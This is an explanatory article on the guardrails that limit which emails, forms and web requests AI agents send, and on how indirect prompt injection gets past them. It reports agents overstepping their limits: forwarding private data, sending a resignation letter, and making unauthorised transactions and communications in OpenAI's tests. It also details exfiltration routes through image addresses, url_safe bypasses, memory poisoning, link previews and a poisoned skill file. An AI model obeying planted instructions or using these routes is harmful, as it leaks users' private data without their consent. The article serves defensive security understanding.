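# Guardrails on what AI agents may send: emails, forms and web requests, and how attackers get past them

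## What an AI assistant can send, and how a stranger can make it send

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by opening a web page or sending an email. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best-known assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, began as chatbots that could only answer. They now read their users' mail and documents, and assistants of this kind can also send web requests, filled-in forms and messages to other people.

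A guardrail is a check or rule that limits which actions an agent takes. Developers put guardrails on sending because an agent may read text written by a stranger, such as a message to its user, and that text can sometimes make the agent send the user's private data to someone who should not have it. Security engineers call such a leak exfiltration.

### A request to summarise an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread email. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action. The tools come from a connector, a link that lets an assistant read, and sometimes change, a user's account in another service. Anthropic's *Gmail* page, which describes the connector between Claude and Google's mail service, lists tools such as search_threads, get_message, forward and send_message. The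 model first calls search_threads. The software runs the search in the user's account and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then calls get_message for each unread email, and the software adds each email's wording to the same text. Finally, the model writes its summary.

The tools for sending sit beside the tools for reading. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page, Claude can search and read a Gmail account and can also send, reply and forward from it, by default with the user's approval each time. (When Anthropic announced the sending part, TechRadar reported a flood of comments from worried users.)

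One of the unread emails might come from a stranger and contain a passage telling the assistant to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses almost the same hypothetical example. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, its next two tool calls search for the tax documents and forward them. These calls look like any others to the software because they come from the same model, in the same format, for the same account. The user may still receive the summary and may not notice anything wrong.

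A prompt injection is text written by an outsider, in material the agent reads, that the model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model, typically into saying something its maker forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else. A jailbreak mostly harms the vendor's reputation, whereas a prompt injection in an email harms the user, who has done nothing unusual.

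Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, the version that concerns agents. They called it indirect because the attacker leaves text where the victim's assistant will find it, instead of interacting with the assistant directly. In one possible attack they listed, a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends emails as instructed. In another, a worm, a planted email makes the assistant forward copies of that email to other people, whose assistants then read it.

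The stranger in the example has to wait until the user asks for a summary, but some newer features remove that wait. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an outsider's email can start the agent. Such a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval.

### Three ways out

Email, the simplest outbound action, can carry whole documents to any recipient the sender chooses, but a person or a program can inspect the recipient field. In the summary example, any forwarding is suspicious because the user only asked for a summary. Forwarding is harder to recognize as an attack when the user's request is broader. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to answer the emails that arrived overnight, one of which leads it to share bank statements with the attacker.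 The agent is supposed to send emails in this case, so only the content and the recipient are wrong. OpenAI therefore advises users to give narrow instructions, but acknowledges that this only makes attacks harder.

A web form sends what is typed into it to whoever runs the site. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser views pages, clicks and types much as the user would, and an agent with those abilities can fill in and submit a sign-up page or a booking form. A free-text field accepts any text, including a paragraph of a tax return. Attacks are harder for a check to spot in forms than in email, because people use such agents to enter their names, addresses and card details into sites, so private data in a form is no sign of an attack.

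The third action, a web request, sends information even though it looks like reading. To fetch a page, a browser sends the site an address, which usually includes a path to the page and often some further values. When someone types "trains to Leeds" into a search engine, for example, those words appear in the address of the results page, so the search company receives them as part of the request. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. An attacker who gets an agent to request an address containing private text can therefore read the text in the log afterwards, whatever the page contains and even if it doesn't exist.

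The software can also make such a request in the background, when it loads an image embedded in an answer or prepares a link preview, and the chat may show nothing unusual. An agent that is only allowed to read the web can therefore still send data, though usually less at a time than an email could hold.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection. In that attack, a visitor types a database command into an ordinary field on a website, and the site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which keep the site's own command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never interprets that text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by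 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that no equivalent exists for language models. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, which it uses only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

Developers use markers, normally hidden from the user, to label where the developer's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin and end. The model is trained to give these parts different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

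Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the labels affect a model's internal activity. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under every label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Since the passages were identical across labels, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output, which is how a planted command reaches an agent. Across four models, the classifier put the probability that this text came from the user at 76 to 88 per cent on average, and the probability that it came from a tool never passed 20 per cent. Text that sounds like a user therefore affects the model's internal activity in much the same way as text that carries the user's label.

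Ye and colleagues tied this to exfiltration with 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the model's internal activity marked the command least strongly as the user's to 70 per cent where it did so most strongly. They probed models of moderate size, 20 to 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work. Still, the result gives David C's argument from first principles a measured mechanism and explains why a better-worded label is unlikely to be enough.

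David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programs of the usual kind can be fixed, but if the model can't be, the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and limit what a successful one can do. OpenAI, writing about Atlas the same month, also judged prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to the scams that people fall for.

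### The lethal trifecta

A model that can be confused puts data at risk when three conditions combine, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In the inbox example, the tax documents are the private data, the stranger's email is the untrusted content, and the forward tool is the means of sending the documents out. This theft fails if any one of the three is missing, which later became a design rule. An assistant that reads only public pages has little to leak, and one that cannot send anything can still write a misleading summary but cannot deliver the documents.

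A single email connector can supply all three, because a mailbox holds private messages, receives text from anybody who knows the address, and sends messages. In other cases the user combines them by accident, by adding a tool that fetches web pages to an assistant that already reads company files. Willison warns mainly about this mixing, since each tool may be well built on its own.

The trifecta describes theft, but an agent can also do damage by sending something when nothing is stolen. OpenAI trained a model to search for injections against the Atlas agent, and one attack it found began with an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The attack happened in OpenAI's own testing and leaked no secrets, and the company used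 the finding to strengthen the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a scheme that covers both theft and this kind of damage. It requires only a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

### Four kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ most usefully in what enforces them: the model itself, a second model, ordinary software, or the user.

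Trained refusal relies on the model to reject injected instructions. During training, Anthropic shows Claude simulated web content containing injections and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply. If that works in the inbox example, the model reads the stranger's passage, doesn't follow its instructions, and goes on with the summary. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail at this point. But Ye and colleagues argue that current models succeed largely by remembering what past attacks looked like, which helps little against a new one. And according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, training shapes what an agent tends to do but doesn't limit what it can do.

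A classifier is a separate program, usually also a trained model, that inspects text or actions and flags suspicious ones. In the inbox example, it can scan the stranger's email before the assistant's model reads it, or check the forward call before the software carries it out. In June 2025, Google listed classifiers that scan incoming content among Gemini's defences. OpenAI doubts that such filters usually catch a well-developed attack, because the best ones now read like routine office mail, and spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie without knowing the background. Claude's Auto mode checks actions instead, and lets many of them run without asking the user unless the automated check flags them. Anthropic warns on its help page that the check "can miss risky actions".

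A hard rule is a guardrail enforced by ordinary software, so it applies regardless of what the stranger's email has led the model to attempt. For the inbox, the software might refuse to forward anything outside the user's company, or withhold the sending tools while the model writes a summary. For web requests, OpenAI lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web, compiled without access to anyone's conversations, already contains that exact address. An address made up to hold a line from a tax return should not be in that index. This rule is designed only to prevent leaks through the address, and doesn't ensure that the page itself is trustworthy. Hard rules also get in the way of legitimate work, such as forwarding the documents to a new accountant.

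User confirmation requires the user to approve an action before it happens. In the example, a card shows the proposed forward, and a user who asked only for a summary has good reason to decline it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need this kind of review, and describes settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The protection depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people look less closely the more prompts they see. Data encoded in a long web address is also harder to spot than a strange recipient.

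Developers classify these defences differently. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) counts user confirmation as a deterministic defence, along with the cleaning of web addresses and policies on which tool calls may follow one another. The pause for confirmation is deterministic, because ordinary software can impose it every time, but the answer comes from a person who may be tired or in a hurry, so the two parts fail for different reasons. Products often combine software checks with a user's decision. When ChatGPT's software detects that a request would carry information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

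## 2023 and 2024: chatbots leak data through images and link previews, and the first checks appear

A chatbot can leak data even if it has no tool for sending anything. In early 2023, the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, had no such tool, but their chat windows displayed Markdown, a notation for adding bold type, links and pictures to plain text. A picture in Markdown is written as a caption and a web address. When a picture appeared in an answer, the user's browser fetched the address without a click, regardless of which site it pointed to. A planted instruction therefore only had to make the model write an image address on the attacker's server with private text added at the end, and the browser would send the text to the attacker when it requested the image.

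Roman Samoilenko found the image leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes a version in which a malicious website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, so the visitor pasted the attack into ChatGPT along with the text. The image used to leak the data was a single pixel.

A few days later the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, independently found the same flaw. It was worse in Bing Chat, which could read the web page the user had open. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, an attacker who planted text in a comment or an advertisement on the page could steal anything else on it. In Rehberger's demonstration, the planted text took control of the chatbot at once, but the image appeared two turns of conversation later, to show that an attacker could choose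 when it appeared. The image's address contained a summary of the page and the chat, including a secret from further down the page.

### Microsoft restricts where images come from

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI the next day. Microsoft's fix relied on a Content-Security-Policy, a header (information a server sends with a web page) that tells the browser where the page's images, scripts and other parts may come from. The browser refuses to fetch them from anywhere else. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Bing addresses, which it needed for features such as creating pictures on request. A planted comment could still make the model write the attacker's image address, but the browser would no longer contact it.

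Rehberger's old attacks stopped working, though he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else. In his 2026 retrospective on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he dates the fix to May 2023, but in his original report he wrote that Microsoft told him about it on 15 June. Microsoft kept the approach. *Piloting Edge Copilot* (Kokatsu, 2024) lists similar restrictions on frames, network connections, styles and media in the Bing service behind the Edge browser's assistant.

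Anthropic chose a different fix for Claude in July 2023, two weeks after Rehberger's report. His Embrace The Red post *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes how Claude stopped loading images automatically and showed a "Show Image" button instead. Data could still leak if a user clicked the button. Google's Bard already had a Content-Security-Policy when it gained access to users' email and documents that September, but the policy allowed very broad Google domains. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains how Rehberger used them to get past it.

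OpenAI did not fix the flaw at first. Rehberger wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins* that the company told him image rendering was a feature and that it planned no change. The flaw was common. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) names 11 products in which he had found it, including Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat.

### OpenAI adds url_safe

OpenAI changed its approach in December 2023 and began checking image addresses in the ChatGPT web app. Rehberger noticed the change the day after a live demonstration in which ChatGPT had still sent a volunteer's conversation to his server. Before showing an image, the app now sent the image's address to a service on OpenAI's servers called url_safe. If the service returned "unsafe", the app did not load the image, so no request reached the attacker.

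Unlike Microsoft's policy, url_safe judged each address separately and still let through some images from arbitrary sites. OpenAI did not publish how url_safe decided, whereas anyone can read a website's Content-Security-Policy. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger guessed that it might look addresses up in Bing's index. In his quick test, 9 of 36 addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, still loaded, enough to leak a little text one character at a time. Willison (2023), in a note under the same title, called the solution "half-baked" and would have expected OpenAI to block images from outside sites altogether.

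The security company Imperva worked out more of the check's logic in 2024. According to its *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, an address passed if it had already appeared in the conversation. This makes some sense, since an address written in advance can't contain a secret the attacker hasn't learned yet. But an attacker who supplies several addresses can still learn something from which one is requested. The check also accepted bare domain names and was more lenient with some large sites. Imperva still thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction, because stealing a lot of text unnoticed had become significantly harder.

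A more basic gap was that the web app called url_safe, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own call. The iPhone app did not have one in December 2023. The Android app lacked it too, and so did the Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024. Rehberger advised OpenAI to run the check on its servers, where it would protect every app. He suspected that OpenAI had put it in the app so that answers could appear on screen as the model wrote them.

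By then ChatGPT also had a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger combined this memory with the image leak. A single visit to a malicious page made ChatGPT save a note, and from then on the Mac app sent every message and reply to his server through invisible images. The leak continued in new conversations because the software added the note to them too.

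He sent OpenAI this demonstration in June 2024, and the company fixed the Mac app in September. The fix only stopped the app from sending data out, so a web page could still write to the memory.

### Black Hat Europe, 2024

Once the phone and Mac apps had the check, Rehberger looked for cases it got wrong. He presented the results at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2024 and described them in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The check trusted whole domains, including some where outsiders can publish pages or rent storage.

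His demonstration began, like the earlier one, with a planted memory. Whenever the user started a conversation, ChatGPT opened a page on a trusted site and followed the new instructions Rehberger had posted there. This let him keep controlling the same user's assistant over time, much as criminals control a network of infected computers.

Getting data out took more work, because the attacker had to see the request sent to the trusted site, and on most large sites only the owner can read the logs. Rehberger found a trusted cloud storage service that shows customers the requests made to their own storage, so he opened an account there and read the stolen data in the logs for his storage.

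Rehberger had told OpenAI about these bypasses in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that some of them still worked in 2025, and that the cloud storage route now also exposed a user's past conversations because ChatGPT had begun to add material from them to each new chat. In *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), the security company Tenable reported that the check also mistakenly trusted a site whose links forward visitors elsewhere. Rehberger says further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat.

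### Approval for plugin actions

Data could also leave ChatGPT through plugins, add-ons that OpenAI introduced in March 2023 to connect it to other services. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, treated fetching pages as less dangerous than changing things. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser makes to fetch a page, and left out form submission. It said only that this reduced certain risks. It also reported that its testers had found ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent and spam email.

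In May Rehberger showed that an attacker could leak information from a user's email through a GET request, without sending any email. The user in his demonstration had connected a plugin from Zapier, a company that links online services, to a Gmail account, and then asked ChatGPT to visit a web page. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how text on the page made ChatGPT read the latest email with the Zapier plugin, put a summary of it into a web address, and open that address with a browsing plugin. Zapier added a confirmation step and required authentication for it, because an attacker who controlled ChatGPT could otherwise have made it click the confirmation link too.

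OpenAI responded on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which acknowledged that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data could make a model take unintended actions. The post advised developers to have the user approve any action with consequences outside the chat, such as sending an email, posting publicly or making a purchase.

Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI's store, at least in its published criteria, ruled out plugins that did not enforce confirmation before taking an action. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program access to their accounts. He tried a few of these and found more plugins that could be misused through a web page. One of them, Chat with Code, could be made to turn a user's private code repositories public.

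OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin only after a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted something on GitHub by itself, apparently by accident. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI said it removed the plugin for not asking for confirmation. So OpenAI did have a rule requiring confirmation, but it was not applying the rule reliably when it reviewed plugins.

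OpenAI later replaced plugins with actions, which developers add to customised versions of ChatGPT, and made ChatGPT itself ask for the approval. If a developer marks an action as "consequential", ChatGPT must ask the user every time before running it. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, ChatGPT treats unmarked actions as consequential unless they use GET requests, for which it offers the user an "Always allow" option.

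An action contacts only the server its developer has named, which limits the risk of that default. But once the user has chosen "Always allow", an injection can fetch private data without a new approval, and the data can then leave by another route, such as an image.

### Link previews

Link previews in messaging apps gave attackers another way to get data out. When someone posts a link in Slack, a workplace chat service, Slack fetches the page and shows its title and perhaps a picture, a feature called unfurling. Discord and Microsoft Teams do much the same. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, from August 2024, explains how this can leak data when a chatbot posts the link. If a planted instruction makes the chatbot put private text in the link's address, Slack requests that address at once, which sends the text to the attacker without the user clicking anything.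 A Content-Security-Policy doesn't block the request, because only the user's browser enforces the policy and the request comes from Slack's server.

Slack unfurls links from apps by default, but a developer can switch this off with two settings in the message the bot sends. In a note on the post, Willison (2024) admitted he had not thought of this kind of leak before.

Unlike this leak, another Slack leak made public that same month needed a click. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions using messages the user can search. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posted an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When a colleague asked Slack AI for a password-like key stored in a private channel, Slack AI found both messages. It replied with a link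 to log in again, and the link contained the key. The reply cited the colleague's message as its source and not the attacker's, which would have made the theft hard to trace.

Slack first called PromptArmor's evidence insufficient, saying the information in its video came from a public channel, which every member can search. PromptArmor argued that the same trick also reached data in private channels. A spokesperson for Salesforce, Slack's owner, later told Candid.Technology that the company had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

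Link previews became a wider problem once people began running their agents through messaging apps. In February 2026 PromptArmor tested OpenClaw, then a popular agent, and reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that it was exposed by default when used through Telegram. Users can fix this by turning off link previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings. When PromptArmor repeated its test with previews off, the data no longer reached its server.

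The firm suspected that many other combinations of agent and app had the same weakness, and set up a public website where people could test their own. It wanted messaging companies to let developers control previews for each chat or channel, and agent developers to use those controls. Neither group can fully solve the problem alone, because the agent writes the link and the messaging app fetches it.

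### A fault in the display

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all treated the image leak as a fault in how the chat window displayed answers, and fixed the display. This was reasonable but partial, since an attacker gains little from stolen data they can't send out. OpenAI distinguished quite sharply between manipulating the model and leaking data. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a web page could write false memories into ChatGPT, the company closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. It fixed the Mac app after he showed that the memories could also be used to send data out.

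Correcting the display did not make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text, and it did not stop data from leaking through links. In February 2024 Rehberger found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, in characters invisible to the user. Clicking the link sent the data out. Microsoft fixed this in July. Amazon stopped displaying links in Q, its assistant for businesses, to address a similar weakness.

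Besides changes to what chatbots display, Rehberger wanted assistants to show users what data an action would send before taking it, and to avoid using sensitive tools automatically, including tools that only retrieve data. In October 2024 he recommended that OpenAI switch off automatic tool use as soon as untrusted text entered a chat. That would have protected against ways of leaking data that nobody had found yet, but the assistant would have to stop and ask the user after reading almost any web page or email.

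OpenAI instead kept working on the addresses, and its later rules for them are much stricter. But Rehberger warned in 2026 that OpenAI developers might not know about the check and could leave it out of a new feature, as had happened with the Mac app.

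## From January 2025: asking the user before an email or form is sent

Rules about where a chat window may load images from do little to secure an agent that visits other people's sites and types into them. OpenAI released such an agent, Operator, in January 2025, at first to a limited group of users. Operator looks at screenshots of web pages and controls a cursor and keyboard, so it can order groceries, answer an email or fill in a booking form. To limit the damage from a wrong order or a misdirected email, OpenAI relied mainly on having Operator ask the user before placing the order or sending the email.

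### What Operator had to ask about

OpenAI based its policy on how much harm each task, and each step within it, could do and how easily that harm could be undone. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants new shoes. Operator could search for them and go to the checkout on its own, but it had to ask before completing the purchase. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

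OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions and stock trades. When a site required a password or card number, the agent handed control of the browser back to the user. OpenAI said the agent took no screenshots of what the user then typed.

On email sites, Operator also ran in "watch mode", which paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI used watch mode there because the agent might inadvertently share sensitive information. Watch mode can check that somebody is present, but not that they are paying attention.

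OpenAI designed these rules mostly to guard against the model's honest mistakes. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors, five of them hard to undo or possibly severe. The errors included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, chiefly confirmations, had cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. It described no experiment testing whether users would spot mistakes, so OpenAI presumably assumed that they would. It promised less protection against prompt injection, calling the same measures "speed bumps for potential attackers".

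### How often the agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks that called for the user's confirmation, and Operator asked for it in 92 per cent of cases on average. In May 2025, after Operator's model was changed, OpenAI reported 94 per cent overall and 100 per cent for financial transactions.

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, scored 91 per cent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this an underestimate caused by limitations of the test. The card also gives both earlier versions of Operator slightly lower scores than OpenAI first published, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results for the most serious actions are more informative. ChatGPT agent asked the user every time before completing a payment or changing who could open a document, and 99.9 per cent of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

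ChatGPT Agent was less dependable at refusing. It declined 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98 per cent for the last version of Operator. It is also less clear than the scores suggest what happens when the user doesn't answer. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, the agent can in some cases carry on if the user ignores a request for feedback, although steps such as checking out a shopping cart need the user's input.

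By July 2026 OpenAI had moved the confirmation policy into written instructions that the model receives when it runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says this lets the company change the policy quickly if it finds a problem. Developers who build products on the model can also adjust when it asks for confirmation, while OpenAI keeps its own policy for high-risk actions. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a summary of the results, reports that the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial confirmations, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones, which is close to Operator's initial score.

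Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a more useful test, which measured what went wrong instead of how often the agent asked for confirmation. OpenAI's models worked in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated, and many files or contacts looked alike, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy.

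| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but its unauthorised communications by only about a third. With Astra it made no real difference to data leaks. This is probably because a payment has an obvious point at which to stop and ask, while private data can leak inside a message that the agent has good reason to send. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from the change of model, not from asking the user. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately hard, so the rates are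 weak evidence of how the agents behave in everyday use.

Asking users for approval is harder when they are away. In late September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. Testers posing as co-workers or online services found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought approval. OpenAI revised the policy and reported that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

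### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. The user chose which sites Claude could enter, and Claude asked before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic also blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*.

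Anthropic has since reduced how often Claude asks most users for approval. In March 2026, its help page described a mode in which Claude wrote a plan, the user approved it once, and Claude carried it out. According to Anthropic, Claude asked again only before certain high-risk actions or anything outside the plan.

The current guide describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks the user before each action. In "skip" mode, it never asks and nothing checks what it does. In automatic mode, the default in the extension's newer side panel, a separate check reviews Claude's actions, and Claude pauses for the user only when needed. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that before Claude submits a form, sends a message or downloads a file, this check compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match.

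### Deciding which click sends the form

When an agent sends email through a connector, it makes a named tool call, so ordinary software can hold every such call until the user agrees. Submissions are harder to catch when the agent works in a browser, because it produces clicks and keystrokes instead. A button marked "Continue" may open the next page of a form or place an order, and the software carrying out the click can't easily distinguish the two.

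In a browser, the model therefore has to work out from the page whether a click commits the user to anything, so OpenAI trains its agents to ask and measures how often they do. Confirmation is a weaker guardrail in a browser than for a connector, because a planted passage that misleads the model about its task may also mislead it about whether to ask.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent mentions the risk that the agent types personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. A web page can send text to its server as it is typed, before anyone clicks "submit". Search boxes do this to suggest completions, and a script on any other page could do the same with a tax number. Asking the user to confirm just before the final click would then be too late, but asking before the agent types would interrupt the user at almost every form.

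If the user takes over the browser to enter passwords and card numbers, the agent never has them and can't send them to anyone. But if users had to do this for all private information, they would be left to fill in the form themselves. Anthropic's rule for its pilot explicitly covered sharing personal data, which is closer to the real danger than a rule about buttons. However, a delivery address is also personal data, so Claude had to judge when sharing it was part of the job.

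OpenAI has published little evidence on this kind of accidental leak. It said confirmations mitigated most of the risk that Operator would give away private data, and it judged the remaining risk to be low after reviewing nine scenarios by hand. It also tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks, and the agent shared nothing by mistake. That is encouraging, but eight tests would probably miss a failure that happens once in fifty forms.

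### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Even when software enforces a pause for the user's approval, the pause doesn't help if the policy classifies the action as harmless. Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft's office programs, can read almost anything its user can open. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams, the company's chat service. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that messages addressed to the user went out immediately, and that the user had no setting to change this.

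Notes to oneself could still leak data, though the exception for them seems reasonable because nobody else receives them. Outlook and Teams could display images from outside sites in these messages, which allowed the same image leak as in 2023. Willison (2026) noted on 26 May that the messages could also contain a link that opens a file without a login, so an attacker who obtained the link could download the file.

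In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for one kind of task, without knowing that five of its 81 lines came from an attacker. The user then asked for a review of the week's work. Cowork collected links to recent files and sent the user a message in Teams. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker.

Cowork never asked for approval. Its record of the task listed the Teams message, but the user couldn't see the harmful content there, even by clicking on the entry. The attack worked in all five trials. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which is more advanced than some models Cowork might choose by itself, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

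PromptArmor published the case as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, because each part worked as intended. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, and a weekly review is a likely task to automate, so the same leak could recur with nobody watching to stop it. The firm advised administrators to restrict what their users, and therefore Cowork, can open. Administrators can also block downloads of sensitive files, but then people can no longer open those files in Word or Excel.

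Microsoft was wrong to base its exception on the recipient, because whether a message to the user stays with the user depends on what Outlook and Teams do when they display it. Developers should exempt such messages only if they stop them from loading external content, and otherwise treat them like any other email.

### What the question leaves out

In Cowork, the user saw no question. A question can also fail because the user learns too little from it, particularly when the model writes it. An example in OpenAI's system card for Operator shows this, although OpenAI presents it as a success. A user asked Operator to check their Gmail, where it found a planted email that seemed to come from the user. Operator told the user it had found an email from them with a link to a survey they had asked it to complete, and asked whether to go ahead.

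Operator did stop to ask, and a user who realized they had sent no such email would say no. But it presented the attacker's story as fact. A user in a hurry could easily mistake the survey for a task they had forgotten, and Operator did not warn them in its question that a stranger might have written the email.

Software can generate a better confirmation question directly from the action. It can show the actual recipient and full text of an email, or the address and data in a web request, as OpenAI's later warning for unverified links is meant to do. The user can then compare what is about to be sent with what they wanted to send. This is easy with a two-line email and much harder with a long report that contains one confidential paragraph.

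### Approval by habit

People also stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users' approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts had risen from 93 to 97 per cent by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure measures how many dangerous commands users approve.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

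Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of the session's length.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers working on theirs may do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automatic check. But the setting was equally artificial throughout each session, so it doesn't readily explain the decline.

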